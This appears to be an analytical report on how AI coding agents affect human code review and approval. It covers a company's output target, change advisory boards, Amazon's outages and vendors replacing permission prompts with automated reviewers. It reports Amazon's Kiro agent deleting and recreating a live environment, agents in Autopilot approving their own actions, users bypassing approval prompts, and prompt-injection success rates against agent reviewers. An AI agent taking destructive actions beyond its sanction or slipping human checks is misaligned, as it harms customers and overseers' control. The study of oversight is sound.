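The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, up from almost none.

### How much of the increase came from AI

The developers who took up AI first were already far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would exaggerate the effect of the tools. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. Because people started in different months, the researchers could also subtract changes that affected all developers at the time.

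Suppose a developer starts using AI in September and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30%. Over the same period, colleagues whose use of AI didn't change go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%. Under this method, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18% (1.3 divided by 1.1).

Output barely changed when the order went out. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. It had been flat before then, which suggests that developers weren't already speeding up when they took up AI.

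The size of the effect depends heavily on how the researchers calculate it:

| Method | Average effect of using AI on monthly pull requests |
|---|---|
| Each developer before and after, with one adjustment for the months after the order | +42% |
| The same, with a separate adjustment for every calendar month | +22% |
| Comparison only with developers who haven't started yet, first method | +14% |
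| Comparison only with developers who haven't started yet, second method | +18%, but not statistically distinguishable from zero |

All four estimates are positive, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain. Its size is uncertain partly because nobody assigned the tools at random. A developer might have started using AI and begun working harder in the same month. Output also rose across the whole company in early 2026, and the stricter methods exclude that shared rise from AI's effect, even if AI caused much of it. The estimates also average people's first weeks with AI together with later months, when the gain was larger. One version of the analysis puts the effect at about double after nine months.

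The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in output. But longer code isn't necessarily more useful, and the researchers had no way to measure what the added changes accomplished.

### Three times the changes, half as many reviewers again

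The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of developers reviewing them by a factor of 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests with a substantive human review fell from about 39% to 21%. A review is substantive, as He and colleagues define it, if the reviewer wrote a comment. The next table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

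| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing in total, but the number of changes that no person looked at grew ninefold. Commented reviews rose from 39 to 65, but there were also 50% more reviewers, so the increase per person was only about a tenth. Measured figures for individual reviewers are consistent with this. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. To comment on 39% of the larger volume, reviewers would have had to comment on 121 pull requests instead of 65.

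A reviewer who approved a change without comment may still have read the code. The change may have been small and sound, or a bot may already have raised the obvious problems. But changes were getting larger, and nothing suggests that reviewers had less to say about them.

The company seems to have shifted more code review to bots than it eliminated. By April 2026, 32% of pull requests had no human review and 16% had no automated one, so at most 16% had neither, and at least half of those without human review had an automated one. The protection this gave depends on whether the bots could stop a change or only comment on it, and the published percentages don't distinguish the two. Late in the study, the company began approving some pull requests automatically.

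These review figures are before-and-after counts for one company. Unlike the output estimates, they have no comparison group, so they can't show how review would have changed without the order.

### A slow queue and a way around it

After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. Reviewers wrote about 9% more comments on the AI-written ones but didn't ask for more rounds of revision.

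Reviewers may have spent the extra time working out what the code was for. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of surveyed developers said code authors were unable to explain a change more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 26% said less often. The 20% could also reflect harder tasks, because nobody assigned changes to AI at random. Automatic approval lowers the figure by shortening the wait for some AI-written changes.

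At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of the company's merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold then fell because a growing share of changes merged without substantive human review. Among pull requests that did receive such a review, the threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

### Why few reverts is weak evidence of quality

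The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that weaker review did not let in much more bad code. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written work soon after it merged. AI-written changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely than other changes to be followed within a week by a bug fix from the same author in the same repository. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to be followed by a new feature, so these developers were mostly making more changes overall.

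That is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that review hadn't got worse. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. An undiscovered security hole causes no revert, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. If fewer people read the code, some faults may also take longer to find.

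The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate stays steady. Developers using AI at the April 2026 level submitted 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts. The researchers had no records of outages or customer complaints, which would have been a better test.

Automated reviewers catch many bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected bugs that people had found and fixed, then gave AI reviewers the pull requests that introduced them. On 1,000 cases from public projects, the best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for an older model, Opus 4.6. The best reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those they found only afterwards.

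The 64.2% is impressive because those bugs had all got past whatever review the project did at the time. It doesn't show that the AI is better than people, though, because the AI missed a fifth of the bugs in the other group, all of which people had caught. The scores also don't count false alarms. Performance was worse on larger changes, and it fell by as much as 25.5% on private company code, where a reviewer more often needs to know how the rest of the system works. The company in He and colleagues' study had private code and growing pull requests, and for most of the period it would have had to rely on weaker models.

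### The target, the tools and the reviewers' habits

The company's own management gave the order, and the way it measured output favoured quick approval. A merged change counted towards the goal even if nobody had read it carefully, and time spent reviewing a colleague's work added nothing to the reviewer's own total. But the order didn't tell anyone to review less, and output rose mainly as people used AI more. A company with the same tools and no target might have had nearly as many changes to review.

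Studies of public projects can help separate these explanations, because no single company's target applies to them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months of 2025. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and their comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Human-written changes in the same projects became less likely to be approved over roughly the same period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient about everything. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals, but people can start looking less closely even without an order to produce more.

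In public projects, merging agent-written changes with no human review may have become less common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, in line with human-written changes. At the company with the target, the share of all changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. The tools alone therefore don't explain the company's drop in human review.

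Agarwal and colleagues warn that their result depends on who counts as a reviewer. 40.1% of the agents' changes were examined only by the developer who had set the agent to work. If that developer counts as the author, many of these changes had no independent approval. A public project can also leave an unwanted contribution waiting indefinitely, while a company that pays for the work wants most of it merged.

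Volume seems to matter too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects in AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and that share held steady. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. The share fell below 30% for contributors who submitted very large numbers of changes, whether or not they showed signs of using AI.

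Newman and colleagues asked reviewers about their experience through 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in the summer of 2026. In the survey, 42% reported more pressure to review quickly and 13% reported less, while 47% said they fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often and 19% said less often. Some of the pressure came from colleagues. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another mentioned needing to merge three pull requests a week, a measure that interviewees thought affected performance reviews. Only 9% of those invited took part, and overloaded reviewers may have been more likely to respond.

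Most of these developers said AI had made their reviews faster and better. But those who used it for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, probably because people with the longest queues were the most likely to try it.

The measure respondents most often picked as helpful was expecting authors to check their own work before requesting review. Some teams also blocked pull requests above a certain size. Both measures reduce reviewers' workload while still requiring approval. The company He and colleagues studied could have tried them, though it might have taken longer to reach its target.

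Users of coding agents turned off permission prompts to avoid waiting at every step. The company didn't have that reason to loosen review, because each change needed only one approval. But approvals took more attention than its reviewers had, and management had set a goal that rewarded getting changes through. He and colleagues don't examine why the technology chief set that goal, so competition may have contributed indirectly.

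### More code, but fewer extra releases

A merged pull request is not yet a product that people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked AI's effects through to software releases, using the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by 30%.

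The gain shrinks at almost every stage:

| Increase in | From autocomplete | Further increase from interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort, much of it human. The two are poor substitutes for each other, so ten times as much code is of little use to a team that can check and combine only slightly more of it. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59% if effort there stayed the same.

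They inferred this human bottleneck from the pattern of shrinking gains and didn't measure how long anyone waited for approval. The drop from 65% more pull requests to 20% more releases spans code review as well as testing, fixing problems and deciding when a product is ready. Releases also vary in size, so developers may have put more into each one. The data cover only public projects, and the release figure includes only developers who had released something shortly before they took up AI.

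*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood's September 2026 report on the study for MIT Sloan, suggests that managers use AI to cut red tape around approvals. That would help when changes are ready and waiting only for approval, but it would do little for a product that still needs testing or that few people want. Apple's store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before the 2025 surge and about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but total use of newly released apps didn't rise in any of the marketplaces where Demirer and colleagues could measure it.

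The company may have doubled its merged changes without delivering nearly twice as much to customers, but He and colleagues had no release records to check this. If releases there grew as slowly as they did on GitHub, much of the code that skipped human review did little to speed up releases. A target based on releases would have given managers less reason to rush every change through review.

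## Change boards and Amazon's outages: adding approvals

The company with the doubling target let human review decline as output grew, but other organisations add approvals, often after something breaks. Traditionally, a committee called a *change advisory board* must approve each significant software change before it goes live. Its members come from outside the team that wrote the change, and they may meet only once a week.

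The best-known evidence on these boards comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys software professionals. Its *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) found that outside approval was associated with slower delivery and recovery, and found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failed changes.

### What the survey measured

Almost 1,000 people took part in 2019. About half were in North America, and about a quarter worked at companies with 10,000 or more employees. The survey asked four questions about the main application or service each person worked on, then sorted the answers statistically into four performance groups. These are the typical answers in the best and worst groups:

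| | Elite performers (20% of the sample) | Low performers (12%) |
|---|---|---|
| How often new code goes live | Several times a day | Once every one to six months |
| Time from finished code to live use | Under a day | One to six months |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Under an hour | One week to one month |
| Share of changes that harm the service and need a fix | 0–15% | 46–60% |

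Respondents whose organisation required an outside board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Few respondents were low performers, so the absolute difference is more modest. If half the respondents had such an approval process, about 17% of that half would be low performers, compared with 7% of the rest.

DORA also tested whether formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate and found no evidence that it was. The report cites a 2014 survey by the software company Puppet in support, but at one point describes heavy approval processes as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean that more approval was associated with fewer failures. That is probably a slip, since the next paragraph cites the same survey for the lack of any such benefit.

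DORA still recommends that a colleague on the same team review and approve every change, with automated tests to catch what the colleague misses. Peer review also satisfies the rule in many regulated industries that nobody may approve their own change. The survey is therefore better evidence about who should approve changes than about whether changes need approval.

### Boards as a response to failure

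DORA concludes that outside approval harms performance, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether the approval or the poor performance came first. A company may set up a board because its releases keep failing, and DORA says organisations often respond to failures this way. Size could also explain some of the link. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse, and DORA suggests that heavy approval and tightly coupled systems were both partly to blame. Old, tightly coupled software could lead a company both to set up a board and to release slowly.

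The same problem could hide a benefit. Suppose 30% of changes would fail at companies with fragile systems, and a board cuts this to 20%. If 20% also fail at companies with sturdier systems and no board, the survey would show no difference, even though the boards prevent a third of the failures at the companies that have them.

Each respondent also described the approval process and the results, so an engineer frustrated by waiting might judge both harshly. DORA gives a margin of error of 3%, which accounts only for chance in a random sample, not for who chooses to answer. Following teams before and after they gained or lost a board would be a better test, especially if the teams were chosen at random.

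### Fifty edits in one release

DORA's explanation is that waiting leads teams to bundle their changes. If a team finishes ten edits a day and the board meets every Friday, the team may as well submit all 50 as one release. DORA reports that its data supported this explanation, which links more approvals to larger, less frequent and riskier releases.

Large releases fail more often because they contain more edits that could go wrong. If each edit independently has a 2% chance of breaking the service, a release of *k* edits fails with probability 1 − 0.98^*k*.

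| Edits per release | Releases a week | Share of releases that fail | Faulty edits a week, on average | Pairs of edits in a release that could clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2% | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 18% | 1 | 45 |
| 50 | 1 | 64% | 1 | 1,225 |

The number of faulty edits stays the same, but each failure is harder to repair. Engineers have to find one bad edit among 50, and if they undo the whole release, they lose the 49 good ones. Edits that are harmless on their own may also clash, which would add faults that the calculation leaves out.

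DORA's failure measure can also make a useful board look harmful. By the same calculation, a board that caught half of the faulty edits would halve the number of faults reaching users, but a weekly release of 50 edits would still fail about 40% of the time, compared with 2% for single edits released without a board. The survey's failure to find a benefit is therefore weak evidence that boards catch nothing.

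The case against delay is stronger. In its guidance on change approval, DORA warns of a vicious cycle. A company responds to outages by requiring more approvals, the longer waits lead to larger releases, and the larger releases cause more outages. The cycle depends on how long approval takes, so a team has little reason to bundle changes when a review takes ten minutes.

### From weekly boards to agents

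A weekly board could not approve an agent's actions one at a time. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, a Codex agent working nonstop would make about 4,350 requests between meetings. Even when people write the code, DORA considers it impossible for a board to approve each change if they release continuously.

Agents can bundle too. If every command requires approval, an agent could put 20 commands into one script and ask once. The user would be interrupted less often but would have more to read, and could more easily miss a harmful line. But bundling doesn't work when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

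DORA's finding about failure rates applies less well to agents. A failed release usually needs a fix or a rollback, whereas a single agent action may send money or delete the only copy of a file. People wrote the code in all the organisations the survey compared, so it can't show how often a user would catch an agent's mistake.

DORA's advice against treating all changes alike does apply to agents. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, for companies that build agents, warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". It lets agents read freely and requires stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. But it recommends one reviewer even for low-risk changes, which comes close to strict approval. Companies can avoid many approval requests by granting standing permissions, which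 AWS says should cover a specific command or resource, never a whole type of operation.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

Amazon added an approval step after an incident in December 2025. Engineers at AWS had allowed Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, to make changes to a live system. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption to a tool that customers use to track their costs.

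Amazon blamed an employee's mistake in setting access permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. But in the same statement, Amazon said it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. This is the strongest evidence that Amazon added an approval, because the company disclosed it while arguing that the incident had little impact.

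Larger outages hit Amazon's shopping site the following March. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* gives the reported losses as 120,000 orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March. On 10 March, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, devoted a weekly operations meeting to the outages.

A briefing note for that meeting, which the Financial Times saw, described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper reported that, according to the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

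The next day, Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, which had drawn inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon also denied the requirement for senior sign-off.

Both accounts could be accurate if the note described a plan that Amazon then dropped. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the note, and that the later one, changed before the meeting, no longer mentioned generative AI. Somebody may have removed that diagnosis because it was mistaken or because it was embarrassing. Without the final instructions to engineers, we can't tell whether the sign-off rule ever took effect.

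Even if Amazon is right about the causes, another approver might have helped. A colleague who knew that the wiki was out of date could have stopped the engineer from following its advice. But a sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes would have applied to this case only if it covered changes that an engineer makes by hand on an AI tool's advice.

### Two reviews for 335 systems

There is better evidence that Amazon tightened approval for its most important shopping systems, whether or not AI was involved. Several outlets reported on internal documents describing a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems, including ordering and payments. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deployment. Treadwell wrote of adding "controlled friction". The reports tie these rules to particular systems rather than to AI, so they don't contradict Amazon's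 denial.

A company might accept the delay because one large outage can cost as much as many thousands of extra reviews. Suppose each order lost on 5 March cost Amazon $1, an average that allows for shoppers who came back later, and each extra review takes 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The $6.3 million loss would pay for 252,000 extra reviews, or about eight per system per day across 335 systems for 90 days. The reset would be worthwhile if it prevented one such outage, unless slower releases also did a lot of damage.

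The reset also differs from the boards that DORA criticises because it covered only critical systems, and a second review can come from a colleague who knows the code. The delay could still have encouraged engineers to bundle their changes. Amazon hasn't published failure rates from before and after the reset, so there is no way to tell whether it reduced outages.

Amazon may also have been short of reviewers. It cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Quinn (2026) argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that mandatory peer review needs the people Amazon has been laying off. Amazon disputes that job cuts caused more outages, but requiring two reviews per change instead of one doubles the reviewing work unless engineers submit fewer changes. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Fortune (2026) that people rely on AI so much that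 "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". If that is common, a second approval may add little scrutiny.

### After the 90 days

A 90-day reset that began in March would have ended in June. There appears to be no public evidence that Amazon extended it or that the disputed sign-off rule was in force later in the year. Amazon also has not announced an end to the peer review it introduced after the December incident.

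In June, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, argued against relying on people to approve agents' actions. Hembree (2026), in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails*, quotes him as saying that people who make these decisions repeatedly start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine prefers automated safeguards, narrow permissions and a named employee responsible for each agent's actions. Hembree points out that Amazon sells agent services and would benefit if customers dropped human checkpoints. Brandwine's argument is about rapid, repeated approvals, so it doesn't conflict with having a colleague review an occasional change to a live system.

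Amazon meanwhile kept urging its engineers to use AI. In February, the Financial Times had reported that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. An October memo to engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), says AI will be at the centre of software engineering. But it also calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes deeply flawed, and warns that using them as targets could do harm. If managers follow the memo, engineers will have one less reason to rush changes through review.

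Speed still mattered at Amazon. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that an AWS team released a new open-source AI model within a week of having the idea. That schedule leaves no room for a weekly change board, though someone may still have reviewed the work.

Amazon's outages seem to have pushed it towards requiring more approval, even as it was cutting staff and promoting AI. The pressure to add approvals is probably strongest just after a failure, when managers know when it happened and how many orders were lost. The time engineers lose waiting for reviews is harder to see because it is spread across many people and days, but it continues long after the outage.

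## Did competition drive the loosening?

While Amazon was adding approvals for its engineers, several companies that sell coding agents were cutting back on the approvals their agents required. Between March and May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, each introduced an automated reviewer that could replace most permission prompts. By mid-August, Cursor and Anthropic had made theirs the default for many users. The timing suggests that the companies were reacting to one another, but they may also have reacted separately to the same impatient users and improvements in AI models.

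### What changed, and for whom

| Date in 2026 | Change | Status | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, gets commands that turn off prompts | Option | Removes it |
| 9 March | VS Code gets a menu that includes Bypass Approvals and Autopilot | Option | Removes it |
| 13 March | GitHub lets administrators run Copilot's workflows without a click | Option | Removes it |
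| 24 March | Anthropic previews auto mode in Claude Code | Option | Automates it |
| Late April | OpenAI adds Auto-review to Codex | Option | Automates it |
| 29 May | Cursor adds Auto-review | Recommended default | Automates it |
| 14 August | Anthropic starts making auto mode the default in Claude Code | Default | Automates it |
| Late October | Anthropic extends that default to most Claude apps | Default | Automates it |

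The first three changes came from Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub. When GitHub (2026) announced the new /autoApprove and /yolo commands, it suggested pairing them with a sandbox. The menu followed three days later (Visual Studio Magazine, 2026). In Autopilot, the agent approves its own actions, retries after errors and works until the task is complete, according to GitHub's April changelog (2026).

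Cursor added an option, Auto-review, and also stopped offering new users an existing one called Ask Every Time. Cursor's *Run Modes* dates that change to 22 May, a week before Auto-review arrived. New users can still get the same effect by choosing the Allowlist setting and leaving its list of allowed actions empty. Under Auto-review, listed actions run at once and other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible. A classifier judges the rest and can allow an action, send the agent back to try something else or ask the user, according to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*.

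Every change in the table that removed a check was optional, and every new default replaced the person with an automated reviewer. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* still listed manual approval as the default in VS Code in November, and the editor shows a warning the first time someone chooses Autopilot. However, agents that work in a worktree, a separate copy of the project, always run without prompts. Techzine had reported in June that a new version of VS Code turned on Autopilot by default for all users. Neowin's *Microsoft releases Visual Studio Code 1.124 with smarter autonomous AI agents* quotes Microsoft's wording, "Autopilot, enabled by default", which probably meant that Autopilot now appeared in the menu without any setup.

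By late 2026, most of the main products offered similar choices but started users in different places:

| Product | Where a new user starts | Looser settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | An automated reviewer | Bypass mode |
| Cursor | A sandbox and an automated reviewer | Run Everything |
| Codex | A sandbox, with the user approving exceptions | Auto-review, Full Access |
| VS Code with Copilot | The user approves whatever the rules don't allow | An AI judge, Allow all, Autopilot |
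| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent | The user approves | Automatic edits, or no prompts at all |
| xAI's coding agent | The user approves whatever the rules don't allow | A classifier, or no prompts at all |

Google makes its loosest setting slightly awkward to reach, since *Gemini CLI settings* says users can turn off all prompts only by typing an extra instruction when they start the program. But the same page shows that, by default, the agent can fill in web forms without asking. xAI's *Permissions*, last updated in July, lists both of the company's looser settings as options. LangChain's *Approval modes* and Alibaba's *Approval Mode* for Qwen Code describe much the same choice between review by a person, review by a classifier and no review.

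The vendors have therefore converged on the options they offer, but not on the default.

### Why a company might drop a check it wants to keep

Suppose two vendors have 100 customers each, and both vendors' agents ask for approval before every action. If one vendor's agent stops asking, 20 of the rival's customers switch to that vendor, but the resulting accidents cost it as much as losing 10 customers. It ends up with the equivalent of 110 customers and its rival with 80. If both agents stop asking, nobody switches, but both vendors bear the cost of accidents and each ends up with the equivalent of 90.

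Each vendor does better by dropping the prompts, whatever the other does, yet both would have been better off if both had kept them. A rule that bound both vendors would solve the problem. But the argument depends on how many customers would switch because of the prompts. If only five would, each vendor would do better to keep them.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analysed a more extreme race, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a skill level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. To a team, winning safely is worth 1 and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

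Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. This is worthwhile if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, which is the highest level at which the second team has no reason to overtake. If its lead is at least *e*, it chooses full safety. With a lead of 0.1 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 10% chance of being safe. If the enmity is 0.5, the chance rises to 20%.

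Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams, extra enmity and, more surprisingly, extra information can each increase the danger. If skills are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each choose a safety level of 0.5. If they know both skill levels, the winner's average safety level falls to 0.33. With five teams, the figures are 0.2 without this information and 0.17 with it.

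Coding agents fit this model poorly. Several vendors can succeed at once, customers can switch back next month, and a deleted database usually harms one customer rather than the whole industry. The model also assumes that extra speed always reduces safety. If auto mode stops more dangerous commands than tired users do, as Anthropic's tests suggest, a vendor can offer both fewer prompts and more protection. The logic of a race fits bypass modes better, because they save time by skipping the check.

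### Did vendors follow one another?

Evidence of competitive pressure could come from the timing of the changes, from documents or testimony naming a rival as the reason, or from customers who left because of the approval prompts.

The timing is some evidence that competition drove the loosening. OpenAI released Auto-review about a month after Anthropic previewed auto mode, and Cursor followed about five weeks later with a feature of the same name. The shared name suggests Cursor was paying attention to Codex, though it is also an obvious name for an automatic reviewer. But Anthropic's preview came only 11 days after GitHub's optional skip, which is probably too soon for Anthropic to have designed and tested auto mode in response.

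Vendors change their products so often that many changes will come soon after a rival's by chance. If six vendors each changed their approval settings three times a year at random, any one change would have about a 70% chance of coming within 30 days after a rival's.

The defaults are better evidence, because a company under heavy pressure should eventually match its rivals. Cursor competes directly with VS Code and made its automated reviewer the recommended default in May. Six months later, VS Code still started most sessions with manual approval. Google and xAI also kept approval prompts on by default, at least in the products above. But all of these products let users turn the prompts off, so users who tire of them don't have to switch products.

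Google's Antigravity is the case that best fits the theory that competition drove the loosening. Google launched the coding product in late 2025, when several rivals already had established agents. TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered Antigravity IDE already has some worrying security issues* reports that researchers at the security company PromptArmor found its agent could run commands automatically under certain default settings. There is no evidence that Google chose those settings to catch up, though a latecomer might accept more risk for that reason. According to Google's current guide, users can require review of every command and file access.

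### What the companies gave as their reasons

In OpenAI's explanation of Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues cite users' frustration and the delays caused by interruptions, writing that a "personal team of expert agents cannot halt production every few minutes". They don't mention a rival. They also want agents eventually to have the same permissions as employees, and suggest in a footnote that this could happen as soon as late 2026. This seems like a plan OpenAI already had rather than a response to Anthropic's preview a few weeks earlier.

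Anthropic's August announcement names a rival, but as a safety comparison, not as a reason for changing the default. Companies rarely say publicly that they loosened a safeguard to keep up with a competitor, so their silence is weak evidence that competition played no part. Internal emails from the weeks before each decision would be much better evidence, but none appear to be public.

Nobody seems to have published how many customers switched products because of prompts, either. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's account of the payroll company Gusto, which it says adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic doesn't say that it was at risk of losing Gusto as a customer.

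### Explanations that do not require a rival

The settings files at OpenAI and the bypass sessions in Claude Code show that many users were already evading approval prompts. That is enough to explain why a vendor would build an automated reviewer even without competitors, but it doesn't fully explain why vendors then pushed the feature on people who hadn't asked for it.

Cursor did this with a pre-ticked "Enable Auto-review" box on its approval prompt. If a user approves a single command without unticking the box, Cursor switches them to Auto-review and keeps them there, according to a reply to *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a post on the company's forum. Some users had deliberately chosen Allowlist and thought their settings weren't saving. A reply to one customer's complaint, *Run mode not respected*, conceded that the box wasn't clear enough about consent.

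Anthropic was more open about it. Claude Code asks people who have set another default whether to switch to auto mode, and keeps their setting if they decline. In newer versions, the prompts for shell commands have a button that approves the command and turns on auto mode. Anthropic also stopped charging individual and Team users for the classifier's extra computing.

Moving people out of bypass mode would be a good safety reason for the loosening. Vendors also have a commercial reason unrelated to rivals. An agent that works through the night uses more computing than one that spends the night waiting for approval, and many customers pay by usage. Microsoft notes that Autopilot uses paid credits the same way interactive chat does.

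Better models could explain why the changes came so close together. At launch, auto mode worked only with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were recent at the time. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising risk and working out what the user wanted. Cursor's classifier runs on a small Google model, with an Anthropic model as a substitute, so a vendor doesn't need its own model to build a reviewer. Once suitable models were available, several companies could have produced similar features within a few months without copying one another. Better models also let agents work unaided for longer, so users had more to lose by waiting for approval.

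The companies also wanted the feature for their own staff. Auto mode is the default for all use of Claude Code inside Anthropic, and OpenAI says Auto-review made it more confident in running long tasks internally without a person watching. Competition may still have driven this, since both companies use coding agents to build their next products faster. If so, competition over the speed of AI development mattered more than customers' dislike of prompts.

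Anthropic had evidence that approval prompts protected people poorly, yet it spent nearly five months testing auto mode before changing the default. If it had feared losing customers every week, it would have had a strong reason to move sooner. But Anthropic did become less cautious. In March, it recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. By September, its *Choose a permission mode* did not list isolation as a requirement, though it said a sandbox would add protection.

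### Customers and incidents that favour more checks

Vendors let large companies, which have security departments, loosen approval more slowly. Auto mode reached individual subscribers on the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), and became their default in August. Anthropic kept it optional for Enterprise customers so that administrators could review the change, and planned to make it their default within about a month. Enterprise sessions still started with manual approval in late September but had switched to auto mode by mid-November.

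Administrators can turn auto mode off. Microsoft and Cursor also let organisations block particular approval settings, and Google has a setting that disables its no-prompt mode. A vendor that wants corporate customers has to offer such controls, so competition can strengthen safeguards as well as weaken them. But not all corporate customers want more prompts. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

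Vendors have also begun to compete on measured safety. In prompt-injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against an OpenAI model with Auto-review and 19.03% against the same model with Full Access. None succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. The tests left out both companies' own browser protections, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Even so, Anthropic evidently thinks a safer reviewer will help it win customers, whereas in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety only slows a team down.

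A product that scores well on these tests isn't necessarily safer in everyday use. The tests measure resistance to attackers, but many accidents happen because an agent misunderstands its user. If customers compare products on one published score, vendors have less reason to improve what the score doesn't measure.

Several products became stricter during the same period:

- In August 2025, VS Code began asking by default before an agent edited system folders or files outside the project, according to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025).
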